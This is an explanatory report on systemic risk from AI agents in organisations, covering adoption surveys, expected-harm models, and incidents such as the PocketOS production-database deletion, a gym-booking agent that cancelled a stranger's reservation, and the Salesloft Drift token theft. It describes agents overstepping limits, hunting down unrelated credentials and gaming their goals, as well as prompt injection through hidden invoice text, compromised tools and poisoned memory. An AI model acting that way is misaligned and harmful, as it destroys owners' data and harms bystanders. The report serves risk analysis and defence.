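# Systemic risks to organisations and governments from accidents and attacks involving AI agents

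## AI agents in organisations and the case for systemic risk

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out with software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases, and government departments have begun to try them. Most writing about the dangers concerns one organisation at a time, such as an agent deleting its owner's files or a thief stealing the agent's password. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system of organisations stops working, not just one member. Bank supervisors have long worried about it because the failure of one bank can bring down others. The argument for systemic risk from agents is that they could link firms and public bodies in a similar way, including many that do not know they are linked.

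### From request to payment

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes an agent as a language model with external tools and data, memory, a planning process and the privileges to act. A procurement agent, one of the guidance's examples, shows how these parts fit together.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to order forty laptops for the new site, for under £30,000, before the end of the month. The agent's software sends the request to a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model can only produce text, so it starts a search of the supplier catalogue by writing the name of the search tool and the input "laptops". The software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. By repeating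 this loop, the agent looks up the firm's existing contracts, emails suppliers for quotes and compares the replies. Its memory, a store of notes from earlier jobs, records that one supplier delivered late in March, so the agent orders from another. When the invoice arrives, the agent checks it against the order and gives the instruction to pay.

The payment system decides whether to send the money by checking the agent's identity, meaning the account and credentials that other systems use to recognise an agent and determine what it may do. A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that proves an identity, so anyone who holds a copy can usually act as its owner. When an instruction arrives with a token attached, the payment system checks that the token belongs to the procurement agent's account and that this account may approve payments of up to £50,000, then sends the money. It does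 not check the reason for the payment, so it cannot distinguish a correct purchase from a mistake or a theft with a copied token, and each is logged under the agent's name.

So an agent's permissions determine the most damage it could do, which security engineers call its blast radius. Their usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its present task needs. The laptop order needs one payment of at most £30,000 to one supplier, but the account allows £50,000 to anybody, indefinitely, because going back to the finance department for every purchase is inconvenient. In the guidance's scenario, the organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts for the same reason, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An intruder who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow then gets all of that access.

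The firm can cancel a mistaken order for laptops, but nobody can undo the effect of an irreversible action, such as leaking data or deleting the only copy of it.

### How far deployment has gone

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Scaling is the stage after experiments and pilots. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent. No more than 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaled use in any single function, such as IT or software engineering, which suggests that a typical adopter runs agents in only one or two parts of the business.

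*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the US research institute RAND, cites similar findings from a survey by Deloitte, another consultancy. Almost a quarter of firms already using AI made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five of the firms considered their governance of agents mature.

Official statistics show less use of AI than surveys of executives do. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, and that only 10 per cent of those used it extensively. These figures cover all AI, so use of agents at scale is presumably rarer still. The ONS explains that surveys of executives produce higher numbers because an executive answers for the whole firm and counts any use within it. The size of the businesses surveyed can also affect the result, since larger firms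 generally report more use of AI. The British figures for agents specifically are older. They come from *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT), for which interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. According to the summary in Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), 16 per cent used AI and 7 per cent of those used agents, or about one business in ninety overall.

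In government, trials still outnumber live systems. ServiceNow, a software vendor with a commercial interest in the results, sponsored interviews with more than 200 US government technology executives. Nearly a third said their agencies were exploring agents, 30 per cent were planning pilots, 22 per cent were running them, and 15 per cent were implementing or deploying agents. GovExec (2026), a trade publication, reported that some agencies struggle to move pilots from the sandbox (a closed test environment) into production, partly because their data are not ready. beSpacific's digest of a news article on research by the market analysts IDC is titled *Over 80% of US government agencies already use AI agents*, but its text reports IDC's finding that few agencies have moved beyond pilots. Survey samples can also be small. IDC surveyed 118 federal, state and local officials for a study that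 Salesforce, which sells agents, publicised in 2026.

Wider counts of government AI, which cover agents among other technologies, also show that much of the activity is recent. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025. Of those with a known stage, nearly 60 per cent were at the pilot stage or earlier. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 uses in 59 public bodies, with 167 of the uses in operation. Agentic AI was the third most common technology in the survey.

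None of these surveys measures what agents have permission to do, which matters more for risk than how widely they are used. A pilot with a working token for the live payment system can do as much damage as a finished product with the same access. A large company could run thousands of agents that pose less risk because they only read documents and draft replies.

### Accidents, attacks and how failures coincide

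An internal accident is harm an agent causes without any attacker, through error, misread instructions, pursuit of its goal by unintended means, or faulty setup. In an example from the Australian guidance, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require reboots.

In an external attack, an outsider causes harm by stealing an agent's credentials, misleading the agent, or corrupting something it relies on. The usual way to mislead an agent is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, a supplier's quotation might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to pay a different account. If the agent complies, it has become a confused deputy, a trusted program with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to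 use them. Insiders can also deceive agents. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an employee outside the IT department asks a software-patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. This case falls between the two categories because the request is malicious but succeeds because the agent was set up badly.

Both accidents and attacks can affect many organisations at once. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. This can happen through a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail because they all depend on the same faulty thing, or through a cascade, in which a failure in one system causes failures in others, which may cause more. The hypothetical cases in the table all involve firms with procurement agents.

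| | Common cause | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Internal accident | A model supplier releases an update that misreads decimal commas. Agents at forty firms overpay their invoices on the same morning. | One firm's agent orders 10,000 parts where the firm needs 1,000. The supplier's agent accepts and buys up the raw material, and a third firm's agent, finding none for sale, halts a production line. |
| External attack | An attacker plants code in an invoice-reading tool that hundreds of firms' agents use, and collects payment credentials from all of them. | An attacker steals the token of one supplier's agent and sends its customers false bank details. Their agents accept the change and forward it to the agents of subsidiaries, which pay the attacker as well. |

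The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the forty firms had bought from several model suppliers, fewer would have overpaid that morning, but using a variety of models does little for the firm that cannot find raw material. That firm needs segmentation somewhere along the chain, which means dividing systems so that a failure in one part cannot reach the others. Correlated failures are also not always systemic. The forty overpaid invoices cost the firms money, but they would become a systemic event only if the harm spread, for example if so many firms ran out of cash or stopped shipping that others could not operate.

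### Who makes the case

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote the May 2026 guidance on AI agents. Two of them are American, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, and to manage them within ordinary cyber security rather than as a separate discipline. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing before automating it.

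The guidance mainly describes problems that spread within one agentic system, although it refers to "systemic risks" and cascading failures. Each of the five scenarios that illustrate its risk categories is hypothetical and takes place inside a single organisation. The guidance is therefore a much better source on what can go wrong with an agent and the systems around it than on what could happen to an economy.

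*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, goes much further. (It refers to Schneier in the third person, so he probably didn't write it.) It opens with a fictional disaster in July 2028. A minor bug hits a major internet provider, and its customers' agents start up replacement servers at other cloud firms. Agents at those firms mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock new customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. The author concedes that experts could quibble with every detail. The story is weak evidence, but it illustrates a mechanism in which each agent does roughly the job its owner gave it and their combined actions cause the harm.

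*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) states the case most formally. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, but the paper, dated 22 August 2026, is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. They chose plausible numbers to show how their equations behave and calibrated none of them to a real deployment or market. They call that calibration the central open problem.

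"Systematic" risk is risk that many agents share, so adding more agents does not average it away, while "systemic" risk threatens the system as a whole. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared AI model turns the first into the second. They conclude that monitoring, redundancy and after-the-fact repair cannot remove the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible, and that only prevention can, either by taking the dangerous ability away from agents or by reducing dependence on a common model. This conclusion assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action, and it is much less forbidding if a well-placed approval step could catch it.

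Jackson's forecast is milder. He expects frequent "normal AI accidents" that together reduce the benefits of AI. Some would cost billions of dollars, but each would fall well short of a national catastrophe.

### The argument in steps

These writers rely on six claims, and evidence could count against any of them. An agent with real authority can harm one organisation if it makes an error or is hijacked. In their argument, the harm reaches many organisations if they share suppliers or if their agents depend on one another. Speed affects how large the damage grows, and weak incentives help explain why nobody prevents it.

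1. Agents hold real authority. The thing to count is agents that can pay, delete, publish or change access rights without a person's approval. If most deployed agents turned out only to read and draft, the rest of the argument would describe a possible future and not a present danger.

2. Agents err, and outsiders can hijack them. Jackson lists press reports of agents wiping company codebases and leaking sensitive information. Incident records and deliberate test attacks can show how often such things happen, and whether the rate falls as models improve.

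3. Organisations share models and suppliers. The name for this is monoculture: reliance by many organisations on the same model, tool or supplier. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found AI in use in 35 of 36 member countries, with generative AI coming largely from commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT or from freely downloadable models such as Meta's Llama. So the sharing itself is easy to show. It is harder to establish that agents on the same model, with different instructions and permissions, would fail on the same day.

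4. Agents depend on one another. In the guidance's procurement scenario other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output without checking it. Between organisations, the relevant measure is how many agents act on a message from another organisation's agent with no independent check. Adoption surveys do not supply it, and of the six claims this one has the least deployment data behind it.

5. Action outruns human response. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents become inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, with little slack in which to notice an error and respond. One can test this by comparing the time from an agent's first wrong step to its first irreversible one with the time that staff need to notice and intervene.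 If payments wait overnight before they settle, staff have the night.

6. Each organisation protects mainly itself. The essay on Schneier's site puts this down to money: firms pay for their own defence, consultancies and cloud companies write reports to sell it to them, and the risk to everybody else falls to governments, which have done little about it. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion from a model in which organisations can infect one another. Each spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the harm it could pass on. Contracts, insurance or regulation may already make firms pay for some of that harm, in which case the shortfall would be smaller than the model implies.

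## How an agent's mistake does damage inside an organisation

Accidents inside single organisations give the most direct evidence that agents hold real authority and sometimes misuse it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, of which 72 did harm in real use. The others are mostly attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, or failures that AI companies found in their own tests. Of the harmful incidents, 62 had no attacker and two were prompt injections, which suggests that most of the harm on record so far came from accidents. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a misfiled invoice, so these counts do not measure how often agents fail.

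### From a login problem to a deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway, both published accounts that reproduce the command that deleted it, so the accident is unusually easy to follow.

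The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem, without asking for help, by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data. It treated the volume as part of staging, but the live database was on it.

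The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave authority over the whole account. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the company's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, ran the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

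The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have been early enough to stop it if there had been a 48-hour delay.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane had restored a backup, but it was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so full recovery took about three days. PocketOS could not have counted on Railway recovering the data. When another customer asked on Railway's support forum for help restoring a production database deleted by mistake, the company's bot replied that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions (persone950, *Database Recovery*).

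Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that did not work, and Railway for the design of its tokens and backups. He wrote that every Railway token had full authority and that Railway kept the backups on the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make it obvious which to pick. He also says Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane posted before the recovery, so his account of what was lost is out of date, but the two still disagree about the tokens. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

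When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model generates it in the same way as any other text. More importantly, the rules did not stop the deletion, though Crane says they matched both Cursor's standard instructions and his own project's. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier case in which an AI assistant from Replit, another programming platform, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

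### Vague requests and missing checks

An accident can also begin with a loosely worded request. In August, ASD (2026), the Australian agency that led the May guidance on agents, issued a notice about a gym booking, based on an ABC News report. A man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, to book his classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked the agent whether there was a way to move up.

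Andrew had asked the agent a question, and while answering it the agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by successfully cancelling the reservation of a stranger at the top of the list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's messages, which told Andrew that he was now third and later, when he asked it to put the other person back, that it could not. ASD describes this as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user wanted.

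Public reports seldom give enough detail to judge how clear the original request was. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which studies coding agents' failures partly through complaints that users posted on the software site GitHub, notes that the complaints often omit the exact prompt. Some owners may therefore say that an agent disobeyed when a bad instruction was partly to blame.

Sometimes a check is missing because people chose to remove it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who turned off the setting that makes a coding agent ask before each command, because the questions interrupted their work. Their agents also had access to credentials for the production database. While debugging, two of the agents deleted temporary tables from it. The developers had created these tables and planned to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything. The organisation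 did not treat the deletions as security incidents, because its rules did not count an authorised, harmless deletion as one. If the agents had named a different table, the same settings could have led to a disaster. The account is anonymous and is not evidence of how common such settings are, but it shows how an organisation can overlook a near miss.

Agents repeatedly confuse test systems with live ones. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the title quotes the agent: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* places 25 of its 199 incidents in the broader class of errors where an agent acts on the wrong system, path, recipient or amount. Another 27 involve unchecked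 authority, where a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit, and 27 involve agents that went beyond the scope of their task.

### Expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula from banking to show how these elements combine. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. For an agent the equivalent is:

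expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability that an agent does harm depends on how long it works before anyone reviews it. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at one in a thousand, the probability is 1.98 per cent over 20 steps and 3.92 per cent over 40, so doubling the time without review almost doubles the risk. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the probability rises slightly less than proportionally with the number of steps, although they write that it rises more than proportionally.

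Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the fraction that nobody can recover. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recoverable fraction as the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. Whether detection comes in time depends on the system as much as on the staff. At PocketOS, a ten-minute response was too late only because the API had no delay.

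An agent's blast radius includes access that it does not normally use. Banks similarly count unused overdrafts when they assess risk, because customers in trouble tend to draw on them. The token at PocketOS made no difference to the agent's work until the agent hit a problem and looked for a way round it.

Suppose an organisation's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and make one destructive error per 100,000 tasks, which is about 36 errors a year on average. If each error destroys everything the agent can reach, and staff recover 90 per cent of the value, the organisation's annual loss depends on the value of what the agents can reach. The values in the table are invented.

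| What the agent can reach | Value at stake | Loss per error after recovery | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file it is working on | £200 | £20 | £730 |
| A team's shared folder | £20,000 | £2,000 | £73,000 |
| The production database | £500,000 | £50,000 | £1.8 million |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. For better models alone to reduce the bottom row's loss to the top row's, the error rate would have to fall from one in 100,000 tasks to one in 250 million.

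A pilot would probably not reveal the problem. A trial of 1,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of producing no destructive error, and it takes about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. A small firm that runs 50 tasks a day would wait five and a half years, on average, for its first error, and until then could reasonably think its agent safe. But a thousand such firms would together have an error every two days, on average. This would produce a steady supply of news stories about small companies losing their data, even though the accidents were unrelated.

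The formula multiplies three averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors are independent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the factors tend to worsen together, because an attack can make harmful actions more likely, hide them from staff and widen the agent's access. In their illustrative simulation, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages. The PocketOS incident suggests that the factors can also worsen together without an attacker, since a single failed login led to both the mistaken repair and the search for a more powerful credential.

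Averages also hide the worst cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An organisation might see dozens of trivial errors and then one that destroys its main database, whereas in the example every error costs the same amount. Some harms also have no agreed price. Nagaraj and Lee doubt that anyone can defend an exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a lost dollar and a breach of regulations, so they treat them as separate kinds of loss.

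### What reliability tests can measure

The error rate in the example is an assumption. The best current measurements of reliability come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dates from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information online and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained mistakes.

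The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, rearranged data and faults deliberately added to the tools. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency here means getting the same result each time, whether good or bad. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². Over five attempts, an agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, because an organisation can easily avoid giving an agent a task that it always fails.

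Over the 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency remained low for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many gave different results when someone rephrased the instruction. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent would need to do this in order to stop and ask at the right moment.

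The safety results were more encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score because a good average could hide rare disasters. They used an AI model to judge whether each agent had broken rules such as checking a customer's identity or charging the correct amount. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was an incorrect charge or refund. The headline finding therefore does not mean that agents are as dangerous as they were two years ago.

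These tests are too small to measure how often errors as rare as the one in the example occur. Each model attempted 191 tasks five times, for a total of 955 ordinary runs. If an agent made one destructive error per 100,000 tasks, researchers would have to repeat all those runs about a hundred times to expect to see one. The tests also cover only two kinds of work, with one set of supporting software for each, and did not include Claude Opus 5, the model in Antipov's report. Rabanser and colleagues measured how unreliable agents are at everyday tasks, but nobody has published a comparable figure for how often agents destroy something important. An organisation deploying thousands of them has to guess that rate.

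Moderate reliability may be enough for an agent that works with a person. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers have widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes, because someone reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be a useful assistant but unfit to work alone.

### Is this just ordinary IT failure?

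In mid-December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard, a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, suffered a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon calls the event brief and attributes it to user error. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. It also quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the Financial Times that there had been two outages, both "small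 but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The two accounts may be compatible, since Gizmodo reports that the other incident did not involve a customer-facing service.

Amazon does not deny that an AI tool took part but, according to Gizmodo, called its involvement a coincidence. The dispute is over what caused the outage, and both sides can be right, because deleting the environment required both the permission and something to use it, in this case the agent.

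The Daily WTF, a website about programming disasters, makes a similar argument about PocketOS, describing the poorly supervised agent as only one cause of the loss. The argument has considerable merit, since Railway's API would have obeyed the same command from a person or a script. In the gym case, IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points out that the weakness was in the booking software, which did not enforce the limits shown on the website. The remedies are also familiar. Amazon responded to its outage by requiring a second person to review access to production systems, which would help whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake.

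Speed alone does not distinguish agents either. An ordinary delete command can remove files as fast as Claude Code, another programming agent, allegedly did in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

An agent, unlike a script, can find its own uses for the access it has. A script written to update web addresses would have used the PocketOS token only for that, whatever else the token allowed. The agent used it for something that no one had asked for or programmed. Many organisations have old tokens with too much authority, and they have avoided harm because the scripts that use the tokens do only a few fixed things and the people who could misuse them mostly don't go looking. An agent that searches for a way past an obstacle may find the token and try it. Similarly, Andrew would probably never have discovered the flaw in the gym's software by himself.

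Testing also gives less assurance about an agent than about a conventional script. A script usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so a successful test is good evidence that the next run will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues set the models to their least random setting where they could, but the results still varied between identical attempts.

Agents may also respond differently from people after an error. Abdelwahab says a person stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make matters worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can build further actions on its first mistake. These claims are plausible, although people sometimes panic and make things worse too. They are also practitioners' judgements, and Abdelwahab's employer has an interest in how readers divide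 the blame.

None of this shows that agents make destructive errors more often than people do. To find out, researchers would need to give engineers and agents the same tasks and access, then compare their error rates. Even if the agents' rate were lower, an organisation could still have more accidents after adopting them, because it would be running far more tasks.

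## How attackers take over agents and their identities

An outsider can exploit an agent's authority by stealing the credential that proves its identity, planting instructions in something it reads, asking it for something the outsider has no right to, or corrupting a tool it relies on. A thief with a copied credential can act without involving the agent, so the model's training makes no difference. The other routes usually involve getting the agent to act against its owner, so a model that is better at recognising these attempts can help.

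### Four routes to the same authority

The Australian Signals Directorate and its allies warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Many of these are tokens for OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account in another without the password. An employee approves the connection once, and the program keeps a token for later use. The security company Rapid7 notes in *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) that a stolen token can give lasting access without a password or second login check. The thief can do whatever the token allows, from any computer the service accepts. The thief sends commands straight to the service, so any rules the owner wrote for the agent don't apply.

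Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives its input. The agent's software combines the developer's instructions with the contents of emails, files and web pages, and the model has to work out which parts to follow as instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards institute NIST, traces the weakness to this lack of separation. The attacker never holds the agent's credentials but gets some use of them for as long as the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

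A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions to do something for a person who lacks them. One example in the Five Eyes guidance is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If an employee who may not open the chief executive's calendar asks the bot when she is seeing the lawyers, it may answer. Prompt injection often produces a confused deputy as well, but a model that ignored every planted instruction could still answer the employee's question.

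Agents also depend on tools that other people wrote, and some agents load new software while they run. An attacker can break into a genuine tool or publish a malicious one under a similar name. According to the guidance, agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool's output goes back into the model's input, so a compromised or malicious tool can inject instructions as well as misuse the access it already has. It may also give the attacker a way into every organisation that installed it.

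In another of the guidance's scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to the agent that sorts its customer support requests, but does not thoroughly review the component's privileges. The agent checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored results, so an attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

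Logs mainly record which identity did what, so all four routes can leave records that look like ordinary work. The routes differ more in the steps needed to remove the attacker.

| Route | Why the logs may look normal | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The service sees a valid token and records the agent's name. | Cancelling the token, or its expiry if it has a short life. |
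| Prompt injection | The agent sends the commands itself, in the middle of a real task. | Stopping the agent and removing the planted text from everything it might read again. |
| Confused deputy | A genuine user makes a request, and the agent has permission to carry it out. | Narrowing the agent's permissions, or checking the user's at every request. |
| Corrupt tool | The agent calls a tool that its owner approved. | Removing the tool and replacing every credential it could have copied. |

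Text planted by an attacker is easy to leave in place, especially in the files where an agent keeps notes for later sessions. In one test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 identified a planted rule about a brand and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete, so the rule was still there in later sessions. GPT-5.2 moved planted text to a different file without identifying it as malicious. If an organisation replaces a hijacked agent's access token without cleaning the agent's memory, the new token goes to an agent that still has the attacker's instructions.

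Standard practice for handling these attacks is unsettled. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public, on NIST's behalf, how to revoke agents' keys and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

### The procurement agent

In the guidance's procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits an agent's authority. This combines a corrupt tool with a confused deputy. The agencies do not specify the tool or the attacker's exact steps, so the details here are invented.

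Suppose the tool looks up delivery dates. It has no access to money, so the firm did not examine it closely. Once an attacker controls it, its next reply contains a delivery date and a request to update one supplier's bank details in the contract file. The agent has permission to edit contracts, and it complies. A week later, an invoice for £28,000 arrives with the new bank details. The agent checks the invoice against the contract, sees that the bank details match and approves the payment, which is within its £50,000 limit.

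The firm's check on payments failed because the agent could edit the contracts it was checking them against. If it had only been able to read the contracts, it would have found a mismatch and could have stopped. The payment limit didn't help because the attacker stayed below it.

In the guidance's version, the attacker also modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. An investigator at the invented firm would find that the procurement agent called an approved tool, edited a contract and made a payment, all within its permissions. Evidence of the fraud would come from the text of the tool's reply, if the firm kept it, or from the real supplier when it eventually asked to be paid.

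Removing the tool ends the attacker's access, but the false bank details are still in the contract, so the agent will keep paying the attacker even though it is now working correctly. The firm has to review every change the agent made since the compromise began, and it may not know when that was. Other agents that rely on this one's output may have the false details too.

### Salesloft Drift

The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 is the clearest real case of attackers using one supplier's credentials to get into many customers' systems. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

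According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company publishes security notices, the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and looked for secrets, then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. In September, The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that nobody yet knew how the intruder had entered the GitHub account.

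Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, and Google judged that stealing these credentials was the main purpose.

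Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the breach. By the time of the September report, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, while the count of 22 excludes any victims that had not disclosed the breach or finished investigating.

The internet company Cloudflare (2025), one of about 22 victims to go public, published an unusually full timeline. The attacker first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days working out how much data it held and how quickly that data could be exported. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare's staff later reconstructed the theft from other logs.

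Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the theft, but did not notify Cloudflare that it was a victim until 23 August. Some Cloudflare customers had pasted secrets into their support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them, and no Cloudflare services were compromised, but each live token could have extended the attack from Cloudflare, a Salesloft customer, to one of Cloudflare's own customers.

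Cancelling the Salesforce tokens did not fully contain the breach. Google had first reported that the problem was confined to the Salesforce connection, but on 28 August it announced that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys at each service themselves.

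The response also interrupted service. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators found only limited reconnaissance there. SecurityWeek reported that the connection was restored on 7 September. Until then, customers' records in the two systems diverged. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, although some of its connections to other services had not yet been restored.

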